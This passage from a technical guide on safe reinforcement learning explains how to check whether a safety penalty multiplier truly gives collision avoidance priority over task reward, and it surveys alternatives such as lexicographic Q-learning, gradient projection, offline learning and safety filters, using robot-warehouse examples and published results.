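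Violations can also fall abruptly. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an adjustable multiplier with different upper limits. On a drone task, the average cost was 13.32 times the permitted level at a limit of 2, 0.23 times at 5, and zero at 10. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents on the Ant-Circle task incurred very high safety costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

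Between jumps, the curve can be flat even though w is too small. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars, with a penalty for every step that its tip spent inside one. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 5 increased the average clearance only from 9.6 to 9.9 millimeters. At 10, the clearance rose to 17.3 millimeters, and collisions fell to 1.0% of episodes from 6.5% at the lowest penalty. A sweep that stopped at 5 would have suggested that larger penalties make no difference.

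Clipping also produces a plateau, because every w above the limit gives the learner the same penalty, and so does group normalization when it cancels w. A plateau at zero may mean that the test was too short. In the speed example, 10,000 test trips would on average contain 2,500 collisions at w = 10, 25 at w = 100 and 0.25 at w = 1,000. The count would probably be zero from w = 1,000 onward, although the collision chance keeps falling. The robot's speed would reveal this, because it still drops by a factor of ten with each tenfold increase in w.

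### Change the task reward

The most informative check is to retrain the agent with the task reward multiplied by 10 and w unchanged. Strict priority uses task reward only to choose between equally safe policies, so the violation rate must stay the same. If it rises, the agent is trading safety for reward.

With a finite multiplier w and no distortion, multiplying the task reward by 10 gives the same ranking of policies as dividing w by 10. A failed test can therefore mean that w is large enough for the original task, but less than ten times the minimum needed. The failure still matters because a later change to the reward could make w too small.

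The designer should also retrain with the task reward divided by 10 and set to zero. In the three-route warehouse with w = 100, the robot already takes the most dangerous route, so a larger task reward cannot make it less safe. Dividing the reward by 10 moves the robot to the main aisle, which shows that the original policy was not the safest available. Setting the reward to zero trains the agent on the safety cost alone, which gives an estimate of the lowest rate the training method can achieve.

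Published experiments show that the right multiplier depends closely on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues scaled the task reward by 0.1, 1 and 10 in a navigation task with a limit on safety cost, and an algorithm adjusted the multiplier during training to meet that limit. The optimal policy was the same at all three scales, but the multiplier it required grew in proportion to the reward, and the agents' costs and returns developed very differently during training. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), the agent needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results when the safety cost of a hole was reduced.

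The task reward an agent collects also grows as it learns. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that agents needed larger penalties on tasks where they attained a higher value. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) describes training runs in which a two-legged robot's violations fell quickly, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the robot earned more reward. Designers should therefore compare violation rates late in training.

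Some software cancels the change of scale, so an agent can pass this test without giving safety priority. When Stooke and colleagues rescaled the gradients, training was nearly identical at all three reward scales. The rescaling made the multiplier easier to set, but it would have made the agent just as insensitive to scale if the multiplier had been far too small for strict priority. Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation and then clipping it has a similar effect when collisions are rare. With w = 5,000, a clipping limit of 10 and a collision on one step in a million, the earlier formula gives an exchange rate of 206. Multiplying the task reward by 10 changes this only to 200 in the original units.

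A bonus for the riskier option avoids this problem because it changes the relative value of the options instead of multiplying all task rewards by the same factor. For example, the designer could give the robot 50 extra units of reward for using the loading bay. A robot that follows strict priority would still take the long way round.

Changing the reward scale can also disrupt learning, as it did for A2C on Catch. To control for this, the designer should multiply the whole weighted sum, including the penalty, by 10. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so if the violation rate changes here too, the cause is the training process.

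### Lengthen the episodes

The designer first runs the trained policy, without retraining, for longer than its usual episode to look for collisions that happen after the point where training episodes ended. If collisions become more frequent soon after that point, the agent never received a penalty for the decisions that caused them. The designer then retrains with the longer episodes to see whether the same w deters those decisions.

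The comparison should use collisions per step, because a robot with unchanged behavior has more collisions in a longer episode. At a constant rate, a collision chance of 0.01% in 200 steps becomes 0.025% in 500.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient multiplier that shows how strongly the horizon matters:

w > R_max / ((1 − γ) · γ^T · H · P_min)

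Here R_max is the highest reward per step, T is the length of the episode, H is the smallest nonzero difference between two safety costs, and P_min is the smallest nonzero probability of reaching a state. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, H = 1 and P_min = 0.01, the formula gives about 75,000 for 200 steps and 1.5 million for 500.

### Offer large rewards for small risks

The last check places the agent in states where it can gain a lot of task reward by accepting a slightly higher chance of collision. An agent that follows strict priority always refuses, while one that maximizes the weighted sum accepts when the gain divided by the added chance exceeds its effective exchange rate. If the robot refuses 5 units of reward for an added chance of 0.001 but accepts 20, its exchange rate lies between 5,000 and 20,000 units per collision.

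This test counts choices instead of collisions, so it can take a hundred trials where a collision count might take a million. It also creates situations that rarely arise on their own, such as the doorway that a worker blocks in one episode out of 10,000. But the agent must be able to perceive both the gain and the risk, and it needs experience with similar choices. Otherwise a bad choice may reflect ignorance rather than the wrong exchange rate.

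Hao's experiment shows that agents with a low collision rate can still have little room for error. All the agents trained with pillars 30 millimeters in radius. Those with only a collision penalty of 10 reached the goal without a collision in 90.2% of episodes at that radius, but in only 18.0% at 55 millimeters. Agents that were also penalized for coming close to a pillar succeeded in 94.3% and 89.4% of episodes, respectively. None of the agents could observe the size of the pillars, so the experiment tested their safety margins, not whether they would trade safety for reward.

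### How many episodes a test needs

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls it very accurate for large n. Showing that a robot's violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

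Published evaluations are often far shorter. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses 100 episodes by default, so observing no failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested each trained agent in 20 episodes and counted a catastrophe when the safety cost exceeded four times its limit. One baseline agent had no catastrophes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. Across six training runs, agents trained with the same method had catastrophes in 8% of episodes.

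Comparing two policies takes many more episodes. Suppose the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each policy then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

episodes, where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 episodes per policy, while telling 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000. A finding of "no significant difference" after a shorter test is weak evidence that changing the task reward had no effect. The designer should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, and run enough episodes to detect it.

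Upper limits from the rule of three are a poor way to compare policies. If one policy has no collisions in 30,000 episodes and another has none in 3,000, their limits differ by a factor of ten only because the second test was shorter. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can lead to incoherent assessments.

When an episode can contain several violations, the designer must also estimate their average number. In *Saute RL* (2022), one algorithm had an average safety cost of 1.02 per episode on a driving task. At least 90% of the episodes had no cost, but the 99th percentile was 39. The chance that ten such episodes would all have zero cost is at least 35%.

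Testing one trained agent over more episodes cannot replace training more agents. Spoor and colleagues found that one fixed multiplier gave a four-legged robot an average return of −2,602 over 10 seeds, with a standard deviation of 6,697. A designer who trained a single agent could have reached very different conclusions about that multiplier depending on the seed. Each of their runs took about 23 processor core-hours, so a sweep of five multipliers with 10 seeds each would take about 1,150 core-hours.

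### Estimating rare collisions with fewer episodes

Importance sampling makes accidents more common in the simulator, then corrects for this by weighting each accident. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains that the weight is the accident's true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator.

In the earlier corridor example, a collision requires two one-in-100 events, a worker stepping out and the sensor missing the worker, so the true rate is 0.0001. If the designer sets both probabilities to one half in simulation, the robot collides on a quarter of its trips. Each event then happens 50 times as often as it really would, so each collision is counted as 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which keeps the average at 0.0001. After 1,000 trips, the standard error is about 5% of the rate, while ordinary simulation would need about 3.3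 million trips for the same precision.

This example assumes that the designer knows how collisions happen. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) stresses that accuracy depends on how the altered simulator samples events. If brake failures can also cause collisions, but the designer has not made them more common in the simulator, the estimate may miss those collisions. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that learn which disturbances to sample more often, including when a system can fail in several distinct ways. They reported more accurate estimates than several baselines on a control task.

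Another option is splitting, in which the simulator saves the states where the robot comes close to a collision and restarts from them many times. If one trip in 100 brings the robot within a meter of a worker, and one in 100 of those near misses ends in a collision, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Estimating the two rates separately takes far fewer episodes than estimating the overall rate directly. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) lists splitting and importance sampling among the methods for estimating probabilities that typically lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 billion.

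### A worked diagnosis

The following results for the three-route warehouse are invented. The designer has set w to 10,000, but the robot still collides on about 1% of its trips. The software divides rewards by a fixed standard deviation of 80 and clips the result to between −10 and 10. The designer's log shows that the learner receives −10 for a collision and 0.0125 for a unit of task reward, an exchange rate of 800. The designer doesn't know whether 800 is enough, so they run the other checks.

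| Multiplier w | Clipping | Task reward | Exchange rate in original units | Collisions in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | On | Original | 100 | 304 |
| 1,000 | On | Original | 800 | 97 |
| 10,000 | On | Original | 800 | 103 |
| 100,000 | On | Original | 800 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | On | Original | 800 | 102 |
| 10,000 | On | 10 times larger | 80 | 296 |
| 10,000 | On | Zero | No task reward | 0 |
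| 10,000 | Off | Original | 10,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Off | 10 times larger | 1,000 | 98 |
| 50,000 | Off | Original | 50,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | Off | 10 times larger | 5,000 | 0 |

Collisions level off at about 100 in the sweep, a rate of 1%. They triple when the task reward is 10 times larger and disappear when it is zero, so 1% is not the lowest achievable rate. The robot is trading safety for reward, and the clipping limit prevents a larger w from stopping it.

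Without clipping, w = 10,000 removes the collisions at the original reward scale but not at the larger one, because it is only five times the 2,000 needed at the original scale. At w = 50,000, the robot passes at both scales, although zero collisions in 10,000 trips is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.03%. The robot also has no collisions when episodes are lengthened to 500 steps, even when it can take the job that wears out its brakes. At that length, the job requires a multiplier of 15,120.

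The designer then opens the fourth route from the first example, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision. The robot takes it on all 100 test trips, because the route's weighted sum is 59.5, compared with 40 for the long way round. Even a test of 10,000 trips would probably have shown no collisions. The order therefore holds for the original three routes but fails when the robot can gain 20 units by taking a very small risk of collision.

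### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The logged exchange rate falls below w | Clipping, compression or a limited value range | Remove that processing step, or apply w after it, and repeat the sweep |
| Violations are still falling at the largest w | The multiplier is too small, or no finite one suffices | Extend the sweep and see whether speed or clearance is still changing |
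| Violations level off but rise with a larger task reward | Clipping at a fixed limit, or w is too small | Compare the logged rate before and after clipping |
| A larger task reward has no effect, but a bonus for the risky option raises violations | Normalization cancels the change of scale | Turn off normalization and repeat both tests |
| Violations fall, then rise again late in training | Forgetting, a weakening normalized penalty, or growing task value | Count the collisions in recent training data and plot the exchange rate over time |
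| Collisions become more frequent beyond the old episode length | The agent never received the delayed penalties, or discounting shrank them | Retrain with longer episodes and recalculate the needed multiplier |
| No violations and almost no task reward | The penalty stopped the agent from learning, or every useful action carries risk | Compare with a hand-written safe policy, or start training from a policy that can already do the task |
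| The agent chooses poorly between equally safe actions | Approximation error or rounding | Repeat with a smaller w, then with float64 |
| Training skips updates or produces NaN | Overflow in 16-bit arithmetic | Repeat in float32 and check whether the skipped batches contain collisions |
| Results differ widely between seeds | Unstable training, or w is close to a threshold | Train more seeds at this w and at a value ten times larger |

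## Methods that keep the objectives separate

At w = 50,000, the warehouse robot still took the fourth route, because in any weighted sum the value of deliveries can outweigh a small enough risk of collision. Several methods avoid adding collisions and deliveries into one number, but the designer must still replace the multiplier with something else, such as a tolerance, a budget or a model of what is dangerous. That replacement can also cause the priority order to fail.

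### Lexicographic Q-learning

The most direct method learns two Q-values for every action. The safety value is minus the expected number of collisions, and the task value is the expected task reward. In each state, the agent

1. finds the highest safety value,
2. keeps every action whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of it, and
3. takes the action with the highest task value among those it kept.

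Skalse and colleagues treat the 1998 algorithm of Gábor and colleagues as the case where the tolerance τ is zero. A tolerance of zero works badly with learned values, because two equally safe actions almost never get exactly the same estimate.

| Corridor | True collision chance | Learned collision chance | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 40 |
| West | 0.0100 | 0.0103 | 55 |
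| Shortcut | 0.0120 | 0.0120 | 90 |

Strict priority picks the west corridor. With τ = 0, the robot keeps only the east corridor and loses 15 units because of a meaningless difference in the estimates. With τ = 0.0005, it keeps east and west and correctly goes west. With τ = 0.002, it keeps all three and takes the shortcut, which adds two collisions per 1,000 trips.

The tolerance therefore permits a small trade. Added risk within it is acceptable for any gain, even a hundredth of a unit, but no gain justifies added risk beyond it. A weighted sum has no such cutoff and would rank the shortcut above the west corridor whenever w is below 35/0.002 = 17,500.

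The robot can use the tolerance again at every decision. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the long run, the loss on the top objective is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of τ = 0.0005 allows five extra discounted collisions per 100 episodes. To guarantee fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, τ must be below 0.000001. But if the learned safety values can be wrong by up to ε, two equally safe actions can appear 2ε apart, so the robot needs a tolerance of 2ε to be sure of keeping both. It may then also keep an action that is actually 4ε worse. Approximation error therefore limits how strict the order can be, as it did for the weighted sum. The values are easier to approximate here, though, because one network predicts numbers between −1 and 0, the other predicts numbers between 0 and 100, and neither has to represent a penalty of a million.

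Learning the task value requires one change to ordinary Q-learning. The usual update uses the highest task value among all actions in the next state. At the three corridors, this would credit earlier actions with the 90 units of a shortcut that the robot will never take. Lexicographic Q-learning takes the maximum only over the actions that pass the safety test, so it credits those earlier actions with 55 units.

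Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a policy that is optimal under strict priority if the states and actions are finite, the agent keeps trying every action, and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. As printed, the last condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the second objective would never affect the choice of action. The condition makes sense if the minimum is taken only over pairs of actions whose values differ. The designer can't compute that minimum beforehand, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, so the safety gap appears here in another form.

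The tolerance can also be a percentage of the best value, which helps when the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards. At 5%, the tolerance for the corridors is about 0.0005. If a completely safe action exists, however, the best safety value is zero, so the tolerance is also zero.

Skalse and colleagues also built a version for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. It first improves safety, then improves task performance while using a multiplier to hold safety close to the level already reached. The algorithm sets and adjusts this multiplier itself.

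The study compared a neural-network version of the Q-learning method and two policy-gradient versions with three constrained algorithms, running each ten times in three environments. On a pole-balancing task with a forbidden zone for the cart, the Q-learning version earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a large grid world with unsafe squares and random slips, it was the safest method but earned no reward. The two policy-gradient versions earned the most there and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms. At a busy road intersection, every method learned to collect more reward but had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random.

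Skalse and colleagues call the intersection result a graceful failure because the agents at least improved on the second objective. The objectives were ranked correctly, but the cars still crashed as often as expected by chance, so keeping the objectives separate doesn't help an agent that can't learn the first one.

### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

Many designers would accept a good enough level of safety. Thresholded lexicographic ordering treats all values beyond a set threshold as equal, much as a risk budget does.

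Tercan and Prabhu object that Q-learning has no sound basis once there are thresholds. It relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works only if the best next action depends on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Suppose the robot may take a total risk of 2% per trip and reaches a junction where the fast route adds 2% and the slow route adds nothing. It should take the fast route if it has taken no risk so far, but the slow route if it has already used the 2%. The Q-table has only one entry for each action at the junction, so it can't distinguish these cases. Adding the risk taken so far to the state would separate them, but it would make the problem larger.

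Strict priority without thresholds doesn't have this difficulty when γ is below 1. The designer can solve the safety problem first, delete every action that isn't best for safety, and then solve the task with the remaining actions. Both steps are ordinary single-reward problems. Tercan and Prabhu accept that very small tolerances protect Skalse and colleagues' method, but point out that the method can then handle only strict priority.

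A further failure occurs in a small maze where reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles comes second. The direct path takes two moves but crosses a bad tile, while a clean detour takes four. The first objective gives a reward only at the goal. With discounting, only the final move into the goal has the full value, so every earlier move falls short of a threshold set at that value. The agent then ignores the second objective and walks over the bad tile. Without discounting, every move meets the threshold because the agent can always reach the goal later, so it never has to go there.

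A tolerance also fails. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the direct path is worth 0.9 at the start and the detour 0.729, so the tolerance must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour. That tolerance also allows the agent to bump into a wall for one move and then go straight to the goal, which is worth 0.81. Bumping into the wall incurs no penalty for bad tiles, so the agent can do it forever and never reach the goal.

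Safety costs usually accumulate during an episode instead of arriving at the end. Tercan and Prabhu cite earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues in which thresholded Q-learning also failed on objectives of this kind.

### Updating the policy only in harmless directions

Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman problem because they don't need to learn an optimal value function. For each objective, they estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to improve that objective fastest. When the gradients conflict, the algorithm can remove the part of the task gradient that would make safety worse.

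Call the gradients g_S for safety and g_T for the task. If g_T · g_S is zero or more, the update follows g_T. Otherwise it follows

d = g_T − (g_T · g_S / ‖g_S‖²) · g_S

For example, let g_S = (1, 0) and g_T = (−3, 4). Following the task gradient alone would reduce safety because its first entry is negative, and the formula gives d = (0, 4). The weighted sum w·g_S + g_T gives the direction (w − 3, 4), which reduces safety at w = 1 and points almost entirely along g_S at w = 1,000. Multiplying every safety cost by 1,000 doesn't change d, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for safety relative to the task.

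*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any number of ranked objectives. It looks for the update closest to the lowest-ranked gradient among those that don't point against any higher-ranked gradient. A specialized projection routine finds this update in about 1 millisecond for three objectives, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried.

An update such as (0, 4) does not change safety, so a policy that starts out dangerous could stay dangerous. To prevent this, the method draws a random number N before each update and considers only the top N objectives. With two objectives, half of the updates follow the safety gradient alone.

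The guarantee has a gap exactly where the objectives conflict. Qiu and colleagues prove that no considered objective gets worse if the step size is at most

2 (g_i · d) / (L_i · ‖d‖²)

for every objective i, where L_i limits how fast its gradient can change. In the example, g_S · d = 0, so the largest permitted step is zero. Any real step may reduce safety slightly. Tercan and Prabhu had already pointed out this problem. If safety curves downward around the current policy, moving at a right angle to its gradient always loses some of it.

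One projection method requires each update to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradients of higher-ranked objectives, by a margin that the designer sets, so that the update improves safety a little while it improves task performance. In two small mazes, the method found policies that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes in seven of ten training runs on one maze and four of ten on the other. These results are better than those of thresholded Q-learning, which fails on both types of problem, but they are not yet dependable.

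Qiu and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones on a map where an agent had three objectives, in order of priority: stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle, and reach a goal. The table gives average returns over ten seeds after a million steps. The best possible score is 100 for the boundary and 0 for the obstacle.

| Method | Boundary | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
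| Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic PPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Qiu and colleagues, without random subsets | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Qiu and colleagues, full method | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle. But it scored slightly lower than the other methods on the boundary, which ranks above the obstacle, so it would come last under a literal reading of strict priority. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing 2 points to the random exploration that remains in a policy during training.

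Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, then move forward, then save energy, and compared the result with ordinary PPO on a weighted sum. Over five seeds, their method earned 108 for moving forward and the weighted sum earned 62. For staying upright, the top objective, their method earned 543 and the weighted sum earned 571, a difference of about one standard error that may be due to chance. They suggest that the random subsets leave less training for the top objective. The weighted sum used the simulator's default weights, so the experiment doesn't show how a multiplier calculated for strict priority would have done.

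Rare violations are a problem for these methods too. If a batch contains no collision and the agent's value network predicts none, the safety gradient is zero and every update counts as harmless.

### Learning from recorded data

An agent that learns offline, from recordings of past behavior, causes no collisions during training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, train such an agent in two phases. Both phases imitate recorded actions but give some more weight than others. The first phase favors actions that led to less cost than average. In the second, an action gets a weight proportional to

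exp(β · A_r − λ · A_c)

where A_r and A_c are its advantages in reward and in cost, and β controls how selective the imitation is. When the estimated cost exceeds a budget κ, the algorithm raises λ.

So λ is again a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts, and the safety requirement is a budget instead of a strict priority. The comparison with other offline methods covered 12 simulated robot tasks, with 250 test episodes per task. The costs in the table are shares of the budget, so any value below 1 counts as safe. LSPC-O and FISOR were the only other methods that met the budget on every task.

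| Method | Reward, 5 speed-limit tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 running and circling tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward of the three. Under strict priority, FISOR would win, since it had a lower cost than LexiSafe on all 12 tasks. Yang and colleagues say they don't count differences in cost below the budget.

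A second experiment compared a version of LexiSafe for several ranked costs with a weighted sum, in a driving simulator where avoiding crashes took priority over avoiding speeding. With the weight on speeding fixed at 1, the researchers tried weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes. None produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce violations. LexiSafe met both limits, in either order of priority. This is the most direct evidence in this group of papers against raising the multiplier. The weighted sum may have failed because the weights were too small to enforce the intended order, or because the offline learner handled large penalties badly. The experiment doesn't settle which, but the lack of reliable improvement with larger weights makes the second explanation more likely.

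The data must also include dangerous situations. If no recorded robot ever entered the loading bay, the agent has no evidence that the loading bay is dangerous. Yang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the recordings cover every situation the new policy might reach, within some constant factor. The amount of data required grows with the fourth power of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the inverse square of the permitted error, so doubling the horizon takes 16 times as much data.

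### Combining separately learned tasks

The three-step choice at the start of this section compares a list of actions, which a robot with continuously adjustable motors doesn't have. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to continuous actions. For each higher-ranked task, a function c equals 1 for an action within a tolerance of the best and 0 for any other. With one safety task and one delivery task, the combined value is

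Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q_T(s, a)

A permitted action keeps its task value because the logarithm of 1 is zero, while a forbidden action can never be selected because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

This method applies the infinite penalty to actions that are clearly worse than the safest one available. The safest action is always permitted, so the robot can still rank its options when some risk is unavoidable, whereas an infinite penalty for collisions made all risky routes tie. As in SAC, the robot chooses at random among the permitted actions, favoring those with higher values.

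The designer can train the safety part once and reuse it. When the warehouse gets a new job, the robot combines the old safety values with values for the new job, which gives it a usable policy immediately. It then improves the task values within the permitted actions. Rietz and colleagues report that this worked on simulated robots with few and many joints, and that the baselines traded off conflicting tasks.

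The tolerance is harder to interpret than before because the learned safety values also include a bonus for keeping future choices random. An action may therefore pass the test partly because it leaves many options open. Qiu and colleagues also object that the method can fail when the Q-values of different tasks have different scales, and that it needs a computationally intensive search to find the best value among continuous actions.

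### Filtering unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the environment and replaces any that could lead to a violation, without changing the reward. Some filters simulate a few seconds ahead, some slow a robot smoothly as it nears a known boundary, and others rely on a calculation of which states still allow the agent to avoid a violation.

Oh and colleagues ask whether such a filter must reduce task performance. Their safe set is the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter does two things in every state of this set:

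- it replaces any action that might leave the set with one that cannot;
- it leaves every other action unchanged.

An agent trained behind a perfect filter provably never fails, even during training, and an algorithm that normally converges to the best policy provably still does so. If the learned policy is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

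To the agent, the filter is part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary problem with one reward. It can do as well as the best safe policy but no better, because the filter never interferes with a safe action and makes every executed action safe. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance equaled or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

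The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the safe set is not empty and that every episode starts inside it. "Safe" means a failure probability of exactly zero. On one trip in 10,000 through the south corridor, a worker steps out and the sensor misses them, so no action that enters the corridor is safe. If every part of the warehouse has a similar risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. Oh and colleagues have in mind systems with bounded disturbances and stated operating conditions, such as a maximum walking speed for the workers.

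Real filters can be overcautious or miss dangers. An overcautious filter blocks safe actions and reduces task reward, but it still puts safety before the task. When a filter misses a danger, it lets the collision happen, and the task policy has not learned to prevent it. During training, an unsafe proposal had the same consequences as the safe action that replaced it, so the policy never learned to avoid proposing unsafe actions. The designer must therefore deploy the policy with the same filter.

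If the environment has no randomness and the time to failure is limited, Massiani and colleagues' penalty leads to the same optimal policies as a perfect filter. The filter also protects the agent during training, but the designer has to find the safe set first.

### Squashing the task value

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but prevents the task reward from outgrowing it. A squashing function f converts any total task reward from zero upward into a number between 0 and 1, for example

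f(R) = R / (R + 50)

The agent then maximizes the expected value of f(R) minus w times the expected safety cost. The task-value range is now at most 1, so any w greater than 1/(safety gap) is enough. In the three-route warehouse, w = 100 is enough, even if someone later multiplies the delivery rewards by 1,000.

Squashing bounds the range but doesn't change the gap. If the choice is between a certain collision and none, w only needs to exceed 1. With the fourth route, the same rule requires w to exceed 100,000. In the speed example, where risk rises with the square of speed, no value of w is large enough even after squashing.

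The squashed score also changes how the robot chooses between equally safe options. Suppose one job earns 40 units for certain, and another earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected reward, 50, so a robot following strict priority as defined here would choose it. But f(40) = 0.44, while the average of f(0) and f(100) is 0.33, so a robot using the squashed score chooses the first. Large rewards also become hard to tell apart, since f(1,000) is 0.952 and f(2,000) is 0.976.

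Dividing by a known maximum avoids this distortion because it is linear. But using R/100 with w = 100 is equivalent to using the original weighted sum with w = 10,000, so the only benefit is convenience.

A designer could instead squash the expected reward of the whole policy, which keeps the ranking of equally safe policies. The range-over-gap rule then fails for policies that randomize. Suppose a safe policy earns 0, and a risky one earns 100 with a collision chance of 0.01. The rule gives a threshold of 1/0.01 = 100, but even at w = 150 the robot does best by choosing the risky policy about 8% of the time. Because f is steepest near zero, a small chance of choosing the risky policy adds more squashed reward than collision penalty. Making the robot always choose the safe policy takes a multiplier of 200.

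Squashing each episode's total reward also complicates training. The value of another unit of reward then depends on how much the robot has already earned in the episode, so the state has to include the running total.

### The evidence for plain penalties

Keeping the objectives separate has not always worked better in experiments. Ray and colleagues used their Safety Gym benchmark to compare constrained policy optimization (CPO) with penalty methods that adjust the multiplier during training. The penalty methods kept the agents' unsafe behavior near the permitted limit more reliably. CPO exceeded the limit in most environments, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. By contrast, two fixed penalties did badly in the original CPO experiments. The adjustable multiplier is one likely reason for the different result.

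The comparison by Skalse and colleagues also supports this. One of the constrained algorithms they tested, RCPO, also uses a penalty with an adjustable multiplier. It earned the second-highest reward among the safer methods on the pole-balancing task and tied for the highest among the constrained algorithms at the intersection, but it earned little in the grid world. Fixed or learned penalties also substantially reduced violations in experiments by Thomas and colleagues and by Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

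These experiments counted violations or checked a budget. They are good evidence that penalties can make agents safer, which is what the designer needs for many applications. But they did not offer the agents large rewards for tiny risks, so they are weak evidence about strict priority.

### Which method fits which situation

| Situation | Method | What the designer must supply | Where the order can still break |
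|---|---|---|---|
| A short, known list of options with clear differences in risk | Computed multiplier | The largest ratio of reward gained to risk added | New options, changed rewards, clipping or normalization |
| No chance events, and failure follows soon after the last chance to avoid it | Computed penalty | The reward range and the longest time to failure | Longer delays or a lower discount factor |
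| The designer accepts some risk in return for reward | Weighted sum | The exchange rate | None intended, but processing may change the rate |
| The designer accepts risk up to a fixed total | Constrained method or adjustable multiplier | The budget | The agent uses the whole budget |
| A few actions per state and frequent enough safety data | Lexicographic Q-learning | The tolerance | The tolerance, used at every decision |
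| Continuous actions and policy-gradient training | Gradient projection | The ranking, and in some versions a safety margin | Finite steps, and batches without violations |
| Recorded data only | Offline two-phase learning | The budget and data that include the dangers | Situations missing from the data |
| One safety task and many changing jobs | Subtask composition | A tolerance for each higher-ranked task | Errors in the learned safety values |
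| A reliable model and states from which failure is always avoidable | Safety filter | The safe set | Dangers that the model omits |
| Task rewards that may grow after deployment | Squashed task value with a multiplier | The squashing function and the safety gap | Very small differences in risk |
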